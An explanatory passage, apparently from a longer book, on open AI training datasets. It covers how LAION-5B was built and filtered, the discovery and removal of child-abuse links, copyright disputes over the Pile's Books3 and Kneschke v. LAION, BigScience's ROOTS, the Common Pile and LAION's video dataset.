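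Some developers tried licences both with and without use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. The Allen Institute for AI removed the restrictions from its training dataset Dolma, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on that data under Apache 2.0. Stable Diffusion's developers switched to an open-source licence and then back. McDuff and colleagues thought developers were unsure what to do about restrictions that no court had tested.

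*License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, covers about 2.9 million models scanned in May of that year. OpenRAIL was still the third most popular family of licences, after Apache and MIT. More than two thirds of the licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. But almost 70% of all models had no licence, so their developers had neither forbidden anything nor clearly given anyone permission to use them.

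## LAION-5B: filtering, withdrawal and repair

BigScience tried to use a licence to control what people did with BLOOM, but LAION put almost no conditions on LAION-5B and mostly left the people who downloaded it to filter out harmful pictures. In December 2023, almost 21 months after the release, LAION withdrew the dataset because a Stanford researcher had found links to child sexual abuse material in it.

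### How LAION chose the pictures

LAION started from web pages saved by Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies billions of them. Web developers can attach a short description to a picture for people who can't see it. LAION collected the addresses of pictures that had these descriptions and used the descriptions as captions. About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the pictures. Each could process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.

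Many image descriptions on the web are useless as captions because they contain only a file name or a string of search keywords. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to find descriptions that matched their images. CLIP converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers with the same number of entries. LAION compared the lists by calculating their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths when each list is treated as an arrow in space. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

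Schuhmann and colleagues kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. LAION chose these thresholds after people inspected samples of the results. The thresholds eliminated about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates. Of the 5.85 billion pairs left, 2.32 billion had English captions and 2.26 billion had captions in other languages. The remaining 1.27 billion had no clear language, often because the caption was just the name of a product or place.

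A high score means only that the caption fits the picture. A pornographic photograph with an accurate caption passes this test as easily as any other, so LAION needed other filters for harmful content.

### Tagging instead of deleting

LAION tried to delete illegal pictures. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how it did this for its earlier, smaller dataset. The volunteers used CLIP to find pictures that might be sexual, then deleted any whose caption or content seemed to involve children. Schuhmann said the filter also removed many harmless pictures, but that this didn't matter because the web had plenty more.

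LAION left most other pornographic and offensive pictures in LAION-5B. A separate program scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, which mainly meant pornographic or sexualised. At the suggested cut-off of 0.5, about 3% of the dataset, or roughly 180 million pictures, counted as unsafe. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to study this material, and thought users should decide what to exclude based on what they were building.

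That is a reasonable policy for legal pictures, because a company making an app for children and a team training a pornography detector need different pictures from the same dataset. But the policy depends on the scores being accurate and on users applying them.

In the launch announcement, Romain Beaumont (2022) of LAION reported that the scoring program correctly classified 96.1% of 3,000 test pictures. The test used a balanced mix of safe and unsafe pictures, but unsafe ones are rare in the dataset, so the figure is a poor guide to how many the program missed. Schuhmann and colleagues reported in their paper that an earlier version caught 96.45% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones. If 3% of LAION-5B is unsafe, a program with those error rates would miss about 6 million unsafe pictures and flag about 450 million safe ones.

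LAION-400M had cruder tags. LAION checked 3,456 of the dataset's pictures by hand and found 12 unsafe ones, only four of which had been tagged as unsafe. Schuhmann thought this wasn't an issue because less than 1% of the pictures were unsafe. But at that rate, the whole dataset would contain about 1.4 million unsafe pictures. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they were a reason to check more.

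LAION's advice to users was also inconsistent. In a standard questionnaire that accompanied the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that putting a model into production using the unedited dataset would be "neither safe nor responsible". But LAION released its list of links and captions under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, and said in the launch announcement that the tags gave confidence that a generative model trained on the data would not produce "unexpectedly unsafe images".

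LAION consulted the University of Washington's research ethics office, which said the project didn't need a formal review because the pictures were public and LAION wasn't intervening in anyone's life. Ethics reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, found no serious problems.

Some users checked the data before releasing anything. Google's developers examined LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Google told the outlet it had used the dataset only for its first Imagen research model, which it never released. A large company can afford such a check and has a reputation to protect, but LAION had made the data available to everyone.

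### Two audits by Birhane and colleagues

The first outside audit of LAION-400M came within weeks of its release. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) began with LAION's online search page. Searches for ordinary words connected with women, including the Spanish for "grandmother", returned pornography, and some results showed sexual violence.

The search page might have caused these results, since it used CLIP to decide which pictures matched a word. The researchers therefore downloaded the captions and web addresses of all 413,871,335 entries. They counted how many entries with particular words in their captions also had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or address. Then they checked how LAION had tagged those entries.

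| Word in the caption | Entries | Entries that also had a listed term | Of these, tagged "unlikely" to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 9,327 (79%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,623 (59%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 4,013 (38%) |

The percentages are probably too high. The list of terms included "hot" and "adult", which have many innocent uses, and if the researchers' program also counted parts of words, it would have found "hot" in "photo". Birhane and colleagues accepted that a proper filter would need to be much more sophisticated. Still, the search results alone showed that pornography was easy to come across. LAION cited the audit as a reason for improving the tags in LAION-5B.

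In the second audit, *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared captions from LAION-400M with captions from the English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 entries from each of the datasets' 160 files, 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. A program trained to detect misogyny and racism estimated the probabilities that each caption was hateful, targeted at a group, or aggressive. They counted a caption as a failure if any of the three exceeded 0.5.

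The failure rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in the larger set, an increase of about 15%. The paper reports 12% because it compares the highest plausible rate for the smaller set with the lowest plausible rate for the larger one. Because the larger set has more than five times as many entries, the number of failing captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

Birhane and colleagues concluded that enlarging a dataset makes its content worse. Their evidence is thin, because they compared only two datasets and LAION had built them differently. LAION had lowered the CLIP threshold for English captions from 0.3 to 0.28, and the researchers acknowledged that this might explain part of the increase in hateful content. The program they used to detect hateful text was also crude. It gave a hostile political headline about illegal immigrants a 90% probability of being hateful,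 a rating people would disagree about.

Their more useful finding is that LAION's tags missed hateful captions. The tagging program scored only the picture, so it could not detect a violent or hateful caption under an innocent photograph. Of the entries below the 0.5 cut-off, which LAION treated as safe, 0.24% had captions that were probably hateful. Because about 97% of the dataset fell below the cut-off, the part that users would keep probably contained more than half of all the hateful captions.

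The researchers did not object to tags, but they wanted LAION to publish several scores, based on both text and pictures, so that someone illustrating children's stories could choose a stricter cut-off than someone making stock photographs. They praised LAION for publishing its data, since nobody outside OpenAI or Google could check those companies' datasets. But they also pointed out that assembling a huge dataset takes less time and money than auditing it, and that auditing usually falls to researchers with few resources.

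### Warnings before the Stanford study

People at LAION knew that the filter for illegal material might miss some of it. According to 404 Media, a researcher asked on LAION's Discord server in 2021 how it dealt with illegal content. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that distributing a link to child abuse images could itself be illegal, and that the team had tried to remove such links but there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

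In August 2022 somebody reported a suspicious entry through Hugging Face, which hosted LAION-5B. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but they had removed it anyway because of the caption. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who noticed the exchange, called the seven-month delay "highly questionable".

Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, responded to Champandard's public criticism by saying that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and had found none. They may well have made that effort, but looking for these images is illegal in most countries, even with good intentions, so nearly everyone who suspected a problem had no lawful way to confirm it.

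### What Thiel found

David Thiel, the chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, could lawfully check LAION-5B with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service his team already used to compare pictures with known abuse images. Thiel, who had worked on safety at Facebook and Instagram, began in September 2023 after a tip from Champandard. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the first sample produced no matches, but he went on to test more.

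PhotoDNA calculates a short code, called a hash, from what a picture looks like, so a resized copy still matches. Thiel also used a simpler type of hash, which changes completely if a single pixel does but is much quicker to compare. His team sent web addresses to PhotoDNA without opening or storing the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, confirmed the matches it could. The team reported its matches to the authorities responsible for getting the pictures taken down.

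*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December, reported 3,226 suspected cases. Outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them, or one for every 5.8 million entries. The other 2,218 were unconfirmed, but not necessarily false alarms.

Thiel considered this a significant undercount. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate, the original number would have been about 43% higher, and he hoped they had disappeared faster. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was between two and five times what he had found.

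Even a very small share matters, because each picture records a crime against a real child. Anyone who downloaded all the pictures in the dataset would have unknowingly acquired illegal images. The effect on trained models is less certain. Thiel thought the images had some influence on what a model could produce, but he did not claim that the change was drastic, since a model can combine what it has learned from legal pictures of adults and children. He was especially worried about images that appeared repeatedly, because a model might reproduce the likeness of a particular victim.

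Thiel told Fortune (2023) that LAION-5B's builders seemed to be enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures. He thought that with help from a child-protection organisation they could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset. He recalled that PhotoDNA had a default limit of five pictures a second, and at that rate checking all 5.85 billion pictures would have taken 37 years. But LAION could have asked for a higher limit, or checked only the 3% with high unsafe scores, which would have taken a little over a year.

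By March 2023 LAION also had a much faster way to check for known illegal files. After a study of how attackers might tamper with a dataset, it had calculated simple hashes, or file fingerprints, of its pictures so that nobody could slip in false ones. Checking these against a child-protection organisation's hash list would have been relatively easy, but LAION did not do so until 2024.

### Withdrawal and cleaning

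LAION took down both LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) called this a temporary precaution and said it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content". It had also spoken to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, and noted that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of such material.

LAION first hoped to finish its review in the second half of January, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*. The review took until 30 August 2024.

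The main difficulty was that a corrected dataset can reveal what its makers removed. If LAION had deleted only the illegal links, the deletions would have amounted to a list of them. Thiel told Hendrix that he had at first thought the team could find the links and get them removed, but had given up on the idea for this reason.

LAION (2024) obtained hash lists from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images. Thiel supplied a third, much shorter list. LAION compared all three lists with the hashes it already had, so nobody needed to open a link.

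| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three added together | | 2,861 |
| Distinct links | | 2,236 |

LAION gave the sum of the three numbers as 2,236, but they add up to 2,861. Probably 625 of the matches were repeats, because the same picture can be on more than one list. Thiel's short list produced the most matches because he had compiled it while studying this dataset.

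LAION also removed links to pictures that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information. The pictures were not illegal, and LAION could confirm the exposure for only some of the 399 links, but it removed all the matches to be safe.

LAION then made two versions of the dataset, called Re-LAION-5B. For the "research" version, it removed entries with an unsafe score above 0.95 if their captions also contained suspicious words. For the "research-safe" version, it removed every entry scoring above 0.45, which eliminated most pornography. LAION therefore deleted many thousands of entries for each link it had matched, which makes the illegal links much harder to pick out from the deletions. Organisations that still had the old dataset could use the new version to clean their copies.

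| Version | Entries removed | Removed per matched link | Size if LAION started with 5.85 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | About 65 million | About 29,000 | 5.79 billion |
| Research-safe | About 176 million | About 79,000 | 5.67 billion |

### Checking LAION's totals

LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5,526,641,167 entries, without saying which version it means. That is about 323 million fewer than the original, and the removals in neither version explain the difference. Even adding the 65 million and the 176 million together leaves about 82 million entries unexplained.

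Rounding explains very little of the discrepancy. LAION seems to have worked out the 65 million and 176 million by applying percentages to a rounded total of 5.8 billion, but using 5.85 billion adds only one or two million. LAION may also have dropped entries it had no hash for, since it says it checked everything in the new dataset against the lists. That is a guess, and its announcement doesn't mention this. The discrepancy doesn't suggest that illegal links remain, but it is awkward for a release that LAION presented as a model of transparency.

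A more important problem is LAION's claim that 2,236 is a "strict upper bound" on the number of suspected links. It is an upper bound only on exact copies of pictures that the partner organisations knew about by July 2024. LAION's simple hashes can't recognise resized copies, and hash lists don't include pictures that nobody has reported. Thiel had found 3,226 suspected cases, almost a thousand more, using methods that could detect altered copies and previously unknown images.

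LAION also subtracted Thiel's 1,008 validated cases from its 2,236 matched links and estimated that the remaining 1,228 were probably dead. This assumes that Thiel had found and validated every working link, but he said he hadn't.

The cleaning was still a large improvement. LAION removed every match to more than 16 million known hashes, and recommended that anyone assembling data from the web get such lists in advance. To get access, researchers now have to state their affiliation and accept that the data may include disturbing content. LAION later used a similar arrangement for the raw videos in LAION-BVD. But it chose the Apache 2.0 licence for the cleaned dataset, which allows any use, while again strongly advising against using the data in commercial products.

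### Who should have told whom?

LAION complained that it learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw normally tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix. LAION argued that Stanford should have done the same, because the links stayed online while LAION didn't know about them.

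Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION before the study came out. Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the report. This is consistent with LAION's account if a journalist sent the copy.

The complaint is fair. LAION took the dataset down within a day of hearing about the study, and might have done so in the autumn if Thiel had told it about his first confirmed matches. But a private report had already gone seven months without an answer, and Champandard had gone to Stanford after failing to get anyone to act. Earlier notice also would not have removed the copies that other people had downloaded.

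### Was openness the problem or the remedy?

LAION argued that an open dataset is the safest kind because anyone can inspect and help improve it. Thiel agreed that he could do the study only because LAION had been transparent about its data. He suspected that companies' private datasets had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted outsiders to be able to audit them too. He told Hendrix he was "not opposed to open-source principles", though some of his colleagues thought open-source models should not exist.

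But he did not think LAION should have released such a dataset to everybody. He told 404 Media that the LAION datasets needed to be "scratched" and that websites should stop offering them for download, though researchers might keep copies and clean them. He said future datasets needed far better selection and safety checks, which should have been there from the start.

Thiel has the better argument. Auditors need access to the data, but the public doesn't need it at the same time. LAION could have given the list to a child-protection organisation before publishing it, which would probably have led to a better audit, since very few members of the public can legally search for these images or have the tools to do it. Almost 21 months passed between the release and the study, during which people trained models on the data.

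The case for openness is stronger when the alternative is a company that never lets anyone inspect its data. Birhane's team could measure hateful captions in LAION's datasets but not in the private ones behind CLIP or Imagen, so the group that had published its data got the worst headlines. If other developers respond by saying nothing about their training data, outsiders won't know whether they have done any better. Thiel saw signs of this in newer image generators, which seemed safer but came with less information about their training.

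### Copies and trained models

LAION could remove the dataset from its own pages and ask others to delete their copies, but it could not force them to. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* noted that an open dataset is hard to clean or to stop from spreading when no central authority hosts the data. Researchers also kept using the old data. In October 2025, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* analyzed that entire dataset, which LAION had taken down almost two years earlier.

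Publishing links instead of images helped a little, because once a website deletes an image, nobody can download it through LAION's link. But people who had already downloaded the images kept them, and cleaning the list did not change models that developers had already trained.

Thiel thought these models did most of the harm. When LAION released the cleaned dataset, he praised its "significant improvements" but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had published an older version of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, and it stayed there for more than eight months after his report. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked Runway why it was still available. A few days later, the day before LAION's announcement, Runway removed it and said the removal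 was planned.

By the end of 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission had, in five cases, ordered companies to delete models they had built on improperly obtained data. Such an order works when one company has the only copy, but Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models derived from this version of Stable Diffusion, many of them on the computers of people no regulator could identify. In November 2024, three months after Runway removed the model, a case study by the child-safety group Thorn, published by the Partnership on AI (2024), reported that offenders were still using models of this kind to make abuse images.

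## Copyright and consent in the training data

David Thiel could find illegal pictures through LAION-5B because LAION had published its list of links. Photographers can search the same list for their own work, and one who found his picture there sued LAION. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book has much less evidence if the company hasn't published its training data. She can try to get the model to repeat her sentences. She can also sue and hope that the court orders the company to hand over its records, but first she has to convince a judge that her suspicion is plausible.

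Publishing the data also creates a legal problem that secrecy avoids. Anyone who trains a model has to copy text or pictures to collect them, but a group that publishes its dataset also distributes those copies, which can be a separate infringement. EleutherAI noticed this early. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) wrote that AI researchers had begun to discuss whether they could legally train on copyrighted work, but that they rarely acknowledged that processing and distributing it might also break the law.

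EleutherAI, LAION and BigScience each released their data differently:

| Dataset | What the group released | Who could get it | If an author takes the original offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | The text | Anyone | The copies remain |
| LAION-5B | Links and captions | Anyone | The link stops working |
| ROOTS | Part of the text | People who commit to BigScience's ethical charter | The copies remain, but the host can stop sharing them |

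### What EleutherAI put in the Pile

Most developers of large language models were relying on Common Crawl for much of their text. EleutherAI wanted more variety, especially academic and professional writing, and combined 22 sources:

| Kind of text | Sources | Size (GiB, slightly more than a gigabyte) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | A filtered sample of Common Crawl; pages that Reddit users had voted up | 290 | 35% |
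| Research | Medical papers; medical abstracts; science preprints; philosophy papers; US health grant abstracts | 170 | 21% |
| Code and technical discussion | GitHub; Stack Exchange; Hacker News; Ubuntu chat logs | 137 | 17% |
| Books | Books3; Project Gutenberg; BookCorpus2 | 118 | 14% |
| Law and government | US court opinions; US patents; European Parliament proceedings | 79 | 10% |
| Other | Wikipedia; film subtitles; YouTube subtitles; maths problems; emails from the bankrupt company Enron | 32 | 4% |

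For each source, Gao and colleagues recorded whether the text was public, whether they had obtained it within the website's terms of service, and whether the authors had consented. They counted unclear consent as no consent, but accepted cases where authors could reasonably expect researchers to use their work. Adding up the sizes of the sources gives these totals:

| EleutherAI's own assessment | Sources | Share of the text |
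|---|---|---|
| Within the terms of service and with the authors' consent | 12 | 36% |
| Within the terms of service but without the authors' consent | 5 | 41% |
| Neither | 5 | 23% |

Using text without its author's consent isn't always wrong. The Project Gutenberg books date from before 1919, so their authors are dead and anyone may copy them in the United States. But EleutherAI itself created one of the sources in the bottom row. Its members used GPT-3 to help think of search terms, then collected the subtitles of 173,651 YouTube videos through an unofficial tool. They argued that the tool was popular and that including such sources did little harm beyond what their wide circulation had already done.

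Gao and colleagues thought it was better to document troubling material than to remove it, much as LAION later preferred tags to deletion. They still excluded some sources. They rejected the Congressional Record, the official record of debates in the US Congress, because it contained a large amount of extremely racist material. They collected and processed stories from Literotica, an erotic fiction site, then dropped them, partly because of racial stereotypes and partly because there was not enough time to check them properly. They left out fan fiction because other text was easier to get.

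EleutherAI's reasons for excluding texts from its training data did not include copyright. It left out the speeches of American politicians, which are largely free to copy, but included a huge collection of pirated books.

A year after the release, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answered a standard questionnaire about the dataset in *Datasheet for the Pile*. They reported that EleutherAI had not told people it was collecting their writing, had given them no way to withdraw consent, and had not studied how the dataset might affect them. EleutherAI held no formal ethics review because it had no board to conduct one. The answers are unflattering, but few developers of large models had answered such questions.

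### Books3

The pirated books were in Books3, which the programmer Shawn Presser had assembled from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. It contained about 197,000 books, judging by its total size and average file size. EleutherAI's other collection of modern books, BookCorpus2, had 17,868. Gao and colleagues wanted books because models can learn from them to keep long texts coherent. They valued Books3 enough to include it one and a half times in each pass through the Pile.

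EleutherAI's researchers wrote that they were following the terms of the website hosting Books3, a volunteer archive called the Eye that also stored the Pile. They added that this was "somewhat misleading" because the copyright owners had not authorised the Eye to post it. Biderman and colleagues described Books3 as almost entirely copyrighted.

EleutherAI's defence was fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Gao and colleagues argued that the rule applied because EleutherAI was not making money from the Pile, because the books had to be processed for training into a form that was no use to someone who wanted to read them, and because a model needed whole books to learn how distant passages relate to each other.

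The last reason is the strongest, at least for training. The first is too simple, because American courts also consider whether the copying harms the market for the original, and it doesn't cover a company that trains a commercial model on the Pile. The second is hard to accept for Books3. Biderman and colleagues wrote that EleutherAI had "heavily processed" everything in the Pile, so that no copyrighted text remained in its original form, but Gao and colleagues listed Books3 among the sources used with minimal processing. Converting a novel to plain text removes its cover and page numbers, but anyone with the file can still read the novel.

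EleutherAI put the whole collection under the permissive MIT licence. It could license its own work this way, but not the 197,000 books, whose rights belonged to their authors and publishers.

In August 2023 the Eye took Books3 down after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. The books had been online for almost three years, and companies already had copies. Meta had listed Books3 in its paper on the first Llama model, and the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden cited that paper when they sued Meta in July 2023. Meta did not name the training datasets in its paper on Llama 2, which came out later that month.

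In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta, mainly because the writers had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. The same month, another judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in 2021, but its later $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers covered books from two other pirate libraries.

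In October 2023, a group of writers that included Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, also sued EleutherAI, along with Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg. They later dropped EleutherAI from the case. Plaintiffs have little to gain from suing a small non-profit, so the decision to drop it is little evidence either way on whether it had done anything unlawful.

These cases give companies a good reason to disclose less about their training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two collections of books and never published a list of the titles. Writers sued OpenAI too, but they had to guess what was in the collections, while anyone could look inside Books3.

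### ROOTS and the people who chose its text

According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), BigScience chose the languages in its dataset mainly by who had joined the project, because it wanted to involve people who spoke the languages and could judge the text. The dataset covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

BigScience's organisers held events with local groups, including Masakhane, which works on African languages, and Machine Learning Tokyo. Participants added 252 sources to a shared catalogue and described each one. They also proposed 456 websites, partly to get Spanish, English and Chinese text from more parts of the world. Sources that people had chosen made up 62% of the final text. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection based on Common Crawl, which native speakers helped to filter. BigScience included OSCAR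 because the project needed a lot of text and wanted BLOOM to be comparable with models trained on the same kind of data.

Choosing languages this way produced very different amounts of text in each. African languages contributed 0.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the total, while Indonesian alone contributed 18 gigabytes. Asking speakers to recommend good websites doesn't add much text if their language has only a few.

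A participant's recommendation also didn't mean that the author agreed, since someone who proposes a newspaper's website usually doesn't own the newspaper. BigScience then took the pages from Common Crawl's archive instead of visiting the sites itself, so a publisher might never have noticed.

The project's data governance group had a more ambitious plan. A library, publisher or other organisation with text to offer would keep its rights and sign an agreement with a host, which would store the text and give researchers access on the agreed terms. Different hosts could store data in different countries under local law. This arrangement would let an archive contribute material that it could not put on the open web. But negotiating with every provider is slow, and the volunteers had booked time on a supercomputer. In practice, participants gathered the sources in one place on Hugging Face, where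 the organisers could control access.

BigScience trained BLOOM on all 1.6 terabytes of its collection but shared only what Laurençon and colleagues call "a large initial subset", along with the tools for collecting and cleaning the text. Outsiders can therefore study much of what BLOOM learned from, but they cannot simply download the whole collection and train the model again. This makes the collection less open than the Pile, which users could download in full.

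Careful governance didn't prevent mistakes either. A bug removed all the GitHub code from BigScience's training data except files under the GPL, which doesn't let people add restrictions. BigScience then released BLOOM under a licence with thirteen restrictions. Lawyers disagree about whether a model counts as a modified version of the code it was trained on. The question matters most for GPL code because the GPL's terms also cover modified versions.

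### Kneschke v. LAION

In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, from a picture agency's website. The agency's terms forbade access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". LAION's software compared the picture with its description, classified them as a match, and added the link and description to the dataset.

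Kneschke argued that the download infringed his copyright and asked the court to forbid it. LAION had not published a copy of the photograph, but it still faced the claim because it had downloaded one to check the caption. It could have published every link it found without downloading anything, but then most of the captions would have been useless.

Two exceptions in German copyright law matter here. Both concern text and data mining, which means using a computer to analyse works for information such as patterns and trends. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the relevant wording in English:

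- Section 44b lets anyone copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them. Copyright holders can opt out, but for works online the opt-out must be machine-readable.
- Section 60d lets universities, research institutes and similar organisations copy works for scientific research if they pursue non-commercial purposes. Copyright holders cannot opt out of this exception.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. Bird & Bird's *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg* explains that the court relied on the research exception, so it didn't have to decide whether the agency had opted out. The judges nevertheless suggested that an ordinary sentence might count as machine-readable because software can now understand it.

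Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. This time the court found that both exceptions protected LAION. It held that Kneschke had not shown that a program could read the agency's sentence as an opt-out in 2021. A court could decide differently about more recent copying, since AI models can now easily read a website's terms. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the court allowed a further appeal. Preiss (2025) reported in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals* that Kneschke had confirmed he was making one.

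The appeal court also thought that making a dataset was research, because people could use it to gain knowledge later. It did not matter that companies could use the dataset, since anyone who gives work away under an open-source approach also gives it to companies. LAION's openness therefore helped it win, although it had also made LAION easy to sue. A company collecting the same pictures for its own product could rely only on the general exception, which photographers could opt out of.

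But this reasoning gives companies a reason to leave the copying to a friendly non-profit. Stability AI supported LAION, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained the model on LAION's data. If the research exception covers the collection and the company never has to ask permission, a photographer's opt-out loses much of its value. The appeal court found no undue harm to Kneschke's interests, which may be right for one preview image. It is harder to say whether that holds for all the photographers in a dataset of 5.85 billion pictures, some of whom now compete with image generators.

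The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for such cases, heard the appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case was only about making the dataset, and that it didn't matter whether anyone had trained a model on it. He confirmed that the download was a copy in the legal sense, so LAION needs a copyright exception.

According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data, because mining meant evaluating large amounts of data and LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. LAION's argument is stronger, since the German law covers the analysis of "one or more" works. Kneschke's chances probably depend more on whether assembling a dataset for others counts as research, and on what counted as a valid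 opt-out in 2021.

The court's decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It may not settle the case, because the German exceptions come from a European directive, and Koch said the court must refer any open question about that directive to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A win for Kneschke would have little effect on the old dataset, which contains no pictures, but could make it much riskier for a German group to collect a new one.

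### The Common Pile

For the Common Pile, EleutherAI and its partners looked for text they could share without relying on fair use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) presented 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, about nine times as much as the Pile. Nine of the paper's 27 authors were affiliated with EleutherAI. Another author was Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2 as a student.

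The group used the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition of an open licence, under which anyone must be free to use, change and share a work for any purpose. A Creative Commons licence that requires only credit qualifies, but one that forbids commercial use or altered versions does not, even if the text is free to read. Restrictions like those in BLOOM's licence would also disqualify a work.

The rule is clear but hard to apply, because people sometimes upload work that isn't theirs and attach an open licence to it. The group called this licence laundering and left out some sources whose labels it could not trust. Nobody can check 8 terabytes of text by hand, so some mistakes probably remain.

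To test whether the text was good enough, the group trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of text without restricting itself to open licences. This is good evidence that a developer could have built a model of that class without Books3. It doesn't show that open text is enough for the best models, since the Llama models were about two years old by then and developers had trained newer models of that size on many times more text.

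An open licence is also weaker than consent to AI training. Someone who put an essay under a Creative Commons licence in 2010 agreed that strangers could reuse it, but almost certainly wasn't thinking of language models. Many of these licences require credit, and there is no obvious way for a model trained on the work of millions of authors to give it. The Common Pile can at least list its sources. It greatly reduces the legal risk of sharing a dataset and partly respects what authors wanted.

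### LAION-BVD

In August 2026, LAION released a video dataset of 1.3 billion links, as it had done with pictures, but it also kept 80 million videos and offered copies to research institutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues explain that downloading is the hard part because the big video platforms can restrict access. They used 2,000 virtual servers and a residential proxy network, which sends requests through ordinary home internet connections so that the requests seem to come from separate visitors. About 97% of the videos came from YouTube, whose terms generally forbid automated downloading.

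In *LAION Big Video Dataset*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues allow only non-commercial research, a stricter condition than the Apache licence on LAION's cleaned picture dataset. They encourage users to respect creators' copyright and the platforms' terms, which is a little awkward given how they got the videos. Limiting the copies to research institutions fits the German research exception better than letting everybody download them, but LAION now relies more heavily on that exception because it is sharing the works themselves.

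The team applied no additional safety filters while collecting the data, reasoning that YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion already moderate uploads. This moderation is a better safeguard than the open web offers, since YouTube checks uploads against known abuse material. But it is odd for LAION to depend on someone else's filter again, because after cleaning LAION-5B it had advised others to get child-protection organisations' hash lists in advance. Checking against those lists would have taken little effort compared with downloading so much video.

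YouTube also moderates videos after they are uploaded. If it later removes a harmful video, LAION's link will stop working, but the copy will stay in the collection unless someone deletes it. The same is true when a parent takes down a video of their children. The dataset's largest category is "People & Blogs", where YouTube users often put personal recordings, with 22% of the videos. LAION could regularly test the 80 million links and delete its copies of videos that are no longer online, but institutions that had already downloaded them would have to delete their copies too.

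## Research on open models and safeguards built into them

EleutherAI's 2021 argument for releasing a large model was mainly about access. This argument mattered less once Meta and BigScience had shared models of GPT-3's size and companies had later published the weights of better models than EleutherAI could afford to train. EleutherAI recalls that as public models improved, it broadened its focus from releasing them to studying the questions they raise.

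A model's final weights show what it can do when training ends, but not when it gained an ability or from which text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Pythia* that researchers had more public language models than ever, but no existing family of models let them follow training closely at several sizes, so EleutherAI built one.

### Sixteen models and their training record

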